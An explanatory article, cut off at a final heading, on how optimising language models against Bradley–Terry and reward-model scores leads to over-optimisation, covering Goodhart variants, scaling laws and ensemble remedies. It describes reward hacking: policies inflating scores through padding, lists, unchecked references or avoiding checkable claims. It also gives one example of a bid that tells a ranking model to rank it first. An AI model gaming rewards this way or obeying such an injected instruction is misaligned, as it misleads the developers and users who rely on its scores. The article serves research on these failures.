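# How optimising language models against ranking scores leads to over-optimisation and gaming

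## How comparisons become a score, and how optimising the score goes wrong

Developers often train, select and filter language models by comparing responses. A person or a second language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical procedure then turns many of these picks into a score for each response or each model. The method suits tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising a meeting or explaining a diagnosis.

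The resulting number is called a proxy score because it stands in for quality, which is harder to measure. Researchers check it against a gold score, a better measure of quality such as careful expert grading or, in simulations, the verdict of a larger judge model. Moderate optimisation usually raises both scores. Under stronger optimisation, the proxy score can keep rising while the gold score stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. One common cause is gaming, also called reward hacking, which can happen without anyone intending it. The model's score rises through a feature that the judge rewards but the task does not need. Extra length is a typical example.

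### From judgements to scores

A peer-ranking metric scores a response by how it places against other responses to the same prompt. One example is win rate, the share of its comparisons that a response wins. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation, for a child, of why the sky is blue, and ten judges compare each pair of three responses, A, B and C. A beats B in 7 of the 10 comparisons and beats C in 9, and B beats C in 8. Each response takes part in 20 comparisons, so the win rates are 80% for A, 55% for B and 15% for C.

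Win rates are easy to read, but they take no account of who the opponents were. Had the judges compared B only with C, B's win rate would also have been 80%, level with A's. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving every item i a score s_i and tying the scores to the chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed results most probable, called the maximum-likelihood scores. In the example, with C fixed at 0, B scores about 1.38 and A about 2.21. With these scores, the formula gives A a 70% chance of beating B, B an 80% chance of beating C and A a 90% chance of beating C, which almost exactly matches the judges' results.

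*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use a closely related method and a scale with smaller units, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. One Bradley–Terry unit is therefore about 174 Elo points, and a lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning.

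The formula also makes assumptions about the judges, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. It assumes that each response has one fixed true value, that each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Using a normal distribution instead gives the older Thurstone model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. The assumption of a single true value matters much more than the exact curve, as the next few examples show.

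### Properties of Bradley–Terry scores

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the scores of A, B and C changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the other items in the fit. If a mediocre explanation wins 90% of its comparisons with each of three plainly wrong ones, it scores 2.2 above them. The same explanation might score 2.2 below the others in a group of excellent ones. A fit can place both groups on one scale only if some comparisons link them, and a high score within a single group may mean only that the other items were weak.

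An undefeated item has no finite maximum-likelihood score. Suppose that A wins all ten comparisons with B and that there are no other data. If the true gap between their scores were 2, the chance of ten straight wins would be 28%. A gap of 5 makes it 94%, and a gap of 10 makes it 99.95%. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which goes back to Lester Ford in 1957. However the items are split into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. Analysts can keep the fit finite by adding a penalty on large scores, but the size of the winner's lead then depends on the penalty as well as the judgements. This is a problem for optimisation because a model that improves against a fixed set of rivals gets closer to being undefeated.

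One number per item also cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, perhaps because A is clearer than B, B is more accurate than C, and C is warmer than A. By symmetry the fitted scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Hamilton and colleagues show that under Bradley–Terry, a cycle in one direction must be exactly as probable as the same cycle in reverse. Here the two probabilities are 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3%. In *Lecture 8* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert argues that human preferences can be intransitive when the choices are complex, and that a single score compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one quantity. Such cycles can also disturb training.

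### Scoring against peers and scoring with a reward model

These tools can rank whole language models or score single responses, and the two uses fail differently. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast them by the amount of data. Chatbot arenas compare each model many times. One arena study made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, over 26,000 per model on average, which is ample for estimating a score for each model. A typical dataset of single responses compares each response only once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, far too few to fit a separate score for each. Separate scores also wouldn't help with a response that nobody has compared yet.

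A reward model, also called a preference model, solves this with a neural network that takes a prompt and one response and predicts a score r. Training adjusts the network so that, across the dataset, the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the choices that judges made. A developer can then score any new response without rivals or a judge. However, the training comparisons cover only certain kinds of response, and the network's scores for other kinds are extrapolations. Scoring a response against actual rivals avoids this extrapolation because a judge looks at the responses themselves, but it needs new judgements every time, and the score depends on which rivals are used.

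Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model does not need to predict win probabilities accurately as long as it ranks responses correctly. This is fully true when the score is used only to pick the best response, but less so for methods that use the size of the score, as most reinforcement learning does.

### Three ways to optimise

All the methods start from a policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy before optimisation is the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over responses drawn from the optimised policy, in units called nats. For example, resampling until a response falls within the reference policy's top sixteenth makes every response in that slice 16 times as probable, so the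 divergence is ln 16, about 2.77 nats.

Best-of-n, the simplest method, draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives its KL divergence from the reference policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, a little less than the ln n that results from sampling only the top 1/n of responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large n grows, the policy can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For ordinary text, where the same response rarely turns up twice among n draws, the formula is close to exact. Beirami and colleagues also showed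 that best-of-n can win at most n/(n + 1) of its comparisons with the reference policy under the proxy score, because by symmetry one further draw has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of all n + 1.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective is the expected proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so a higher β penalises drift more heavily. Beirami and colleagues restate the closed-form optimum, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 1, if one response scores 2 points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², about 7. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 55. Lowering β therefore optimises harder. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 has the same effect, though it would not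 change best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can also move the policy much further from the reference than best-of-n can. OpenAI reported reaching a KL divergence of about 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall, which would require an n of around 60,000 with best-of-n.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper DeepSeekMath, trains a model by comparing its responses to the same prompt. The policy samples a group of responses, and a reward model or an automatic check gives each a reward. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) defines a response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, while a separate KL term in the training loss limits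 drift. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and give advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rewards of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05 give the same advantages, so differences too small to mean anything, perhaps caused by noise in the judge, push the policy as hard as large ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, describes a related bias in tasks with right and wrong answers, where dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, that answer has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer when eight are correct.

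### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it, each with a counterpart in ranking: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

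The regressional variant occurs wherever the proxy is the goal plus noise. Of many responses, the one with the top score is probably good, but noise in the judging has probably also raised its score, so its quality tends to be lower than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It treats this variant as the easiest to handle, since one can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far to discount a high score. In ranking, the discount corrects expectations but does not improve the choice, because the same response still comes first if every score shrinks by the same proportion.

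In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves responses into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a reward model was trained on comparisons between answers of 50 to 300 words, where the longer ones were mostly better because they left less out. If it learned that longer is better, it will be roughly right in that range, but it will also give a 3,000-word answer a very high score. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the learned rule was too simple from cases where the relationship really changes beyond the observed range. The length example could be either, depending on whether the training data contained any sign that extra length eventually stops helping. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart with the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart can set in suddenly and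 with little warning.

Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, human-written answers with references may win more often because their writers checked the facts, which both improved the answers and produced the references. A policy that learns to append references without checking any facts wins more often without becoming more accurate, and references stop being evidence of accuracy.

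In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goals works against the metric. For example, a company that knows which language model will rank the bids in a tender might add a sentence to its bid telling the model to rank that bid first. The ranking can then be wrong even though the person running it made no statistical mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the four mechanisms often occur together, so a single inflated score may have several causes.

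### The best of sixteen

In a simple model of the regressional case, a response's quality Q and the judge's error E are independent, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is S = Q + E. We draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest S.

The largest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average. Since S has a standard deviation of √2, the winner's expected proxy score is 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in S, so a response with score s has an expected quality of s/2. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.25, and the remaining 1.25 is error. The KL divergence is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats.

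The same calculation for other values of n gives the following:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The proxy score overstates the gain in quality, and the absolute gap widens as n grows. The best of 16 samples beats a fresh draw from the reference policy in 16 cases out of 17 (94%) by proxy score, but in only about 83% by true quality. True quality still rises with each increase in n, at half the rate of the proxy score, so increasing n with this judge brings smaller gains than the proxy score indicates but never does harm. From their experiments with simulated judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) similarly concluded that if independent noise were the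 proxy's only fault, the gold score would have to keep rising with the proxy score, so a measured fall must have another cause.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a close relative of this toy model, in which responses have independent normal gold scores and the optimiser has only the outcomes of M pairwise comparisons. They proved that no policy within K nats of the reference policy can gain more than σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of the gold scores and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The gain is therefore limited by the drift allowed or the drift the data can support, whichever is smaller. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons support about 7.6 nats of useful drift and a million support about 14.5, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the limit on the gain by only 38%. They then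 tested the predicted square-root-of-logarithm law on real text, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge to label up to 300,000 comparisons, from which they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The theorem gives only an upper limit on what the best use of the data can achieve, so a policy that keeps optimising a flawed proxy after the useful drift has run out can still get worse.

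Quality can stop rising or fall only if the error depends on the response's quality or has unusually fat tails. A variation on a counterexample in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) illustrates the first case. The judge is perfectly accurate on very good and very bad responses, but its errors on middling ones have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. An error of four or five points is more common than a response of that quality, so most high-scoring responses are middling ones that the judge overrated. Hard selection therefore keeps mostly middling responses, however high the proxy score goes, even though the judge is unbiased at every level of quality.

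### Heavy-tailed error

Heavy tails cause a different failure. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The sizes of fortunes and of financial losses are standard examples, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines how severe Goodhart's law is. They call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

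Kwa and colleagues applied the idea to policies under a KL penalty. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Suppose first that we select for U above some threshold and that V and X are independent. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the expected V returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises, because a very high U nearly always comes from a very high X and so carries almost no information about V. Moderate selection still improves V, so the expected V rises at first and then falls back to where it started.

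Their main theorem concerns the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this by keeping the policy near familiar responses. When the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy can be constructed by moving a small amount of probability onto responses with extremely high scores. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for t of at least 1. A policy that produces responses scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If the threshold is raised to a million and the policy produces such responses once in 100,000 cases, the average gain is still about 15 points, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for best-of-16.

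A KL penalty depends on the average drift from the reference policy, which is negligible here because almost every response comes from that policy unchanged. Average utility therefore barely changes if utility is light-tailed, and the rare extreme responses owe their scores to error. No fixed β rules out such policies, because the gain in score can be arbitrarily large while the penalty is arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They do not claim that training must lead to it, since other policies also score highly and the result depends on how training proceeds. When error and utility are instead light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, they prove that relaxing the penalty increases the optimal policy's expected utility without bound, much as in the table above.

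Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but found none that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Still, the evidence suggests that heavy tails are not why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think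 it more likely that error and utility depend on each other, so that the features which earn undeserved reward also make responses worse.

A bounded or light-tailed reward removes the catastrophic case. Win rates are bounded because no response can win more than 100% of its comparisons, whereas an unregularised Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit. Bounding can be harmful where large differences are real. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading system that would learn to ignore huge losses if its rewards were capped. A bound also doesn't stop a score's errors from depending on the true quality of the response. If a judge prefers padded answers, for example, a model can reach a 100% win rate through padding alone.

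## A preference model optimised too far: experiments with a simulated judge

By 2022, several research groups had seen responses get worse while a reward model's scores for them rose. Nobody had measured the effect carefully, because human judgements are expensive and the differences are small. Estimating a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, and plotting a curve takes many such estimates. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for its InstructGPT assistant, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model can score millions of responses cheaply and always gives the same response the same score.

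The rest of the experiment followed ordinary practice. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy from OpenAI's GPT-3 series wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one, with the starting policy averaging zero.

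One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. Results for a single prompt vary erratically, and the gold score for this one recovered at still larger n. Averaged over many prompts, however, the gold scores followed smooth curves.

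### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they found

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In both, α is the gain per unit of distance before over-optimisation sets in, and β is how fast over-optimisation reduces that gain. Their values depend on the proxy and the method.

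Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying out different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of drift, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter.

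The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gold score is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

Suppose, for example, that α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. These are invented values, since Gao and colleagues show theirs only in plots.

| n (approximate) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
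|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at about 147 samples per prompt. Drawing 22,000 samples per prompt takes several thousand times as much compute as drawing six, but produces responses that are no better.

By the same calculation, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 nats to about 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

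The best-of-sixteen table, in which the judge's error was independent noise, fits the best-of-n formula with α about 0.93 and β almost zero. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues, who attribute the shortfall in α mostly to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

### What moved the curves

Larger proxies had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was the same for every proxy size, and only β changed.

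More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. Repeating the data did not solve this. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and lower is better. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The gold scores after optimisation followed the same pattern.

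Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in the only two sizes Gao and colleagues tested. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

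Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and also to produce the same over-optimisation. A policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either score, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

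### The KL penalty as a brake

In these experiments, the KL penalty made a policy stop drifting from the initial policy sooner, but penalised and unpenalised policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold score. The penalised policy had a higher proxy score, so its proxy score overstated its quality by more. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to stopping training early, and caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

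A penalty or a fixed KL budget is therefore useful only if the developer knows roughly where the gold score peaks. Without gold scores, the developer cannot tell from the rising proxy score whether the policy has passed that peak.

Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons as the policy changes could help more. Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate the benefit, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances from each round add together. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 4 gains about 1.2, while four runs of distance 1, each with a new proxy, gain 1 each, or 4 in total. The formula also predicts even larger gains from ever shorter rounds, but that prediction doesn't hold because the formula fails at small distances. Gao and colleagues did not test the predicted benefit of retraining.

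Most later measurements of over-optimisation use this design with different models and data. Several studies reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score, including *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which used a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and a proxy of 1.3 billion. Researchers have also extended the approach to judges that write out their reasoning and to training without a reward model. In the second case, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning still fits.

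### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed their square-root-of-logarithm law as such a formula and tested it with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. A chat model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Each response appeared in only one comparison, giving 300 per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

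They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, which allows best-of-n up to about 8 nats. For each proxy they recorded the peak, the highest average gold score at any n they tried. As the number of comparisons M increased, the peak rose in line with √ln M. With the gold model's exact labels, R², the share of variation explained, was 0.97 to 0.99. The fit was nearly as good, at 0.95 to 0.96, when they instead drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n by reweighting the sampled responses by exp(r/β), which gives the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

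The evidence for a √ln M shape is weaker than the R² values suggest. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in ln M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √ln M is nearly a straight line in ln M, so ten proxies per fit can hardly distinguish the two. Statistical tests did favour √ln M for the two larger proxies. The data clearly rule out faster growth, since fits proportional to √M and M reached only 0.80 and 0.57 respectively. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts.

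### Why the gain has a ceiling

The law comes from the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved in a simplified model, where gold scores are independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As before, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. The reference policy knows nothing about the gold scores, so its responses score μ on average, and the gain is the amount by which the optimised policy's expected gold score exceeds μ:

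gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

If σ = 1, p = 1% and M = 10,000, the data term is ln 201, or about 5.3. With a budget of 4 nats, the budget is the tighter limit and the gain is at most 2.83. With a budget of 10 nats, the data term is the tighter limit and the gain is at most 3.26, so the last 4.7 nats do not raise the bound.

The proof has one part for each term in the minimum. The part about drift uses a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity f and any two probability distributions: the average of f under the new distribution is at most the KL divergence between them plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times the chosen response's gold score minus μ, for some positive number t. Under the reference policy, the choice is unrelated to the gold scores, and the normal distribution gives a logarithm of at most t²σ²/2. Dividing the inequality by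 t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t. The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, where the right-hand side equals σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. At best, a policy can choose the best of the relevant responses in the data, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N), and a similar argument with exponentials gives a bound of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) here. The extra 1 accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

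Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of this upper bound when the budget and the data are large. With M comparisons, their method picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair of them, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, it ranks 774 responses.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow roughly like ln(pM). Ten times as much data then justifies only about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many samples. The rule gives the budget's rate of growth but not its size, because p is a stylised quantity that a developer can't readily measure. In the experiment, they found the best n using the gold scores, which a developer would not have.

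The model also leaves out generalisation. It assumes that a policy can gain only by choosing responses that appear in the comparisons, but the experiment used new test prompts, so the proxies had to generalise to responses that were not in the comparisons. The agreement between the model and the experiment is encouraging, but it does not confirm the model's assumptions.

### A ceiling is not a fall

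The theorem explains why the gold score stops rising but not why it falls. In the construction that comes close to the limit, each response's proxy score is its posterior mean, the gold score expected given all the comparisons. In the best-of-sixteen example, the posterior mean for the quality of a response with proxy score s was s/2.

Aouad and colleagues prove that, with such a proxy, any policy's expected gold score equals its expected proxy score. Optimising the proxy harder therefore never lowers the expected gold score. If the data contain no information about a response, its posterior mean is μ, and optimisation does not favour it. When the useful information runs out, both scores level off.

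A real reward model is a neural network that scores every response, including responses unlike any in its training data. For example, it may score an extremely long answer very highly where the posterior mean would be close to average. The fall in gold scores must therefore come from the difference between the trained network and the posterior mean. Limited data make such errors more likely, but the bound has no term for them and no counterpart to Gao and colleagues' β.

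### Averaging several reward models

If the fall comes from errors in the reward model, one remedy is to train several reward models in the hope that they make different errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed, because human raters often disagree. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, differing only in data order and the random starting values of the final layer.

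The experiments compared three ways of combining the proxies' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose four proxies give one response a score of 2 and the fifth wrongly gives it 7, while all five give another response 2.8. The mean favours the first response, by 3 to 2.8. The lowest score favours the second, by 2.8 to 2. With a penalty of half the variance, the first drops to 1 and the second stays at 2.8.

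With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation under either of the cautious methods. The mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. With exact labels, final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy, and with noisy labels they were up to about 75% higher. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy required a coefficient of 0.2, and this larger penalty lowered the final gold score considerably. A better proxy thus lets a policy drift further before it needs to be stopped. Coste and colleagues left open whether the results hold for larger models, other datasets and reward models that developers retrain during optimisation.

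Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, each with a different random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. These models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

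This disagreement makes an ensemble useful. In best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts, single reward models of the largest size reached an average win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining reached 90%. Under reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with the pretraining ensembles, but it did not disappear. Coste and colleagues had used ensembles whose members all share their pretraining, which take less compute to train.

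Even the more varied ensembles failed where all the members made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data, whether they used the ensemble or some of its individual members. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, because these contained fewer claims that could be wrong. An ensemble's uncertainty estimate is based on disagreement between its members, so if they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, the combined score is wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low.

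The scores also have to be comparable before they can be combined. Because Bradley–Terry scores are only relative, one member's scores for a prompt might all be 5 points higher than another's. Taking the lowest score would then always select the same member's. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

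The compute that ensembles require is another obstacle, particularly when each model needs separate pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* used a single network with three output layers and reported benefits similar to those of three full reward models. But its three scores come from the same internal representation of the response, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they will share many errors.

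### Changing how the reward model learns

Other researchers have tried to make a single reward model more reliable. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary Bradley–Terry training makes the sizes of the network's internal representations too uneven, which leads to extreme scores. They added a penalty that pulls the scores in each training batch towards a sum of zero. This improved the reward models' accuracy on familiar prompts and responses, on new prompts, on responses from new language models, and on new prompts and new models together. In a training run with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty also led to a policy with 40% shorter responses and a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge.

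Hong and colleagues use "over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model fits its training data at the expense of accuracy on new data. This differs from a policy exploiting a fixed reward model, though solving the first problem should help with both. Their penalty restrains extreme scores but does not identify which features deserve a high score, so a moderate but consistent preference for the wrong feature could remain. In its review of remedies, *UMM-RM* (2025) similarly argues that a single reward model can keep systematic biases even after such improvements.

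*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. Most earlier studies had not used prompts from a different source. One method, GRM, regularises a reward model by also training it to generate text. Its gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n as n increased. The gold score for ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, rose modestly under best-of-n but fell under PPO. A remedy that works for one way of optimising may therefore fail for another.

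In Zhang and colleagues' own method, the reward model learns to predict ratings for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, as well as the winner of each comparison. A padded but otherwise ordinary response might win a comparison, but it should do badly on the verbosity rating. When they instead trained a separate model for the attributes and averaged its scores with those of a Bradley–Terry model, the results under best-of-n were worse than with the Bradley–Terry model alone. Good attribute ratings are scarce, so the attribute model was weak and made the averaged scores less reliable.

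They then trained one network on both tasks, with a shared internal representation. This gave higher gold scores than the other methods under both PPO and best-of-n. Scoring with only the Bradley–Terry output worked about as well, which suggests that learning the attributes had improved the shared representation. The best-of-n test used at most 405 samples, or 5 nats, and the policy had 2 billion parameters. The method also depends on accurate attribute ratings. If raters mistake confident writing for correctness, both outputs can learn the same error.

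### The gold model is not a person

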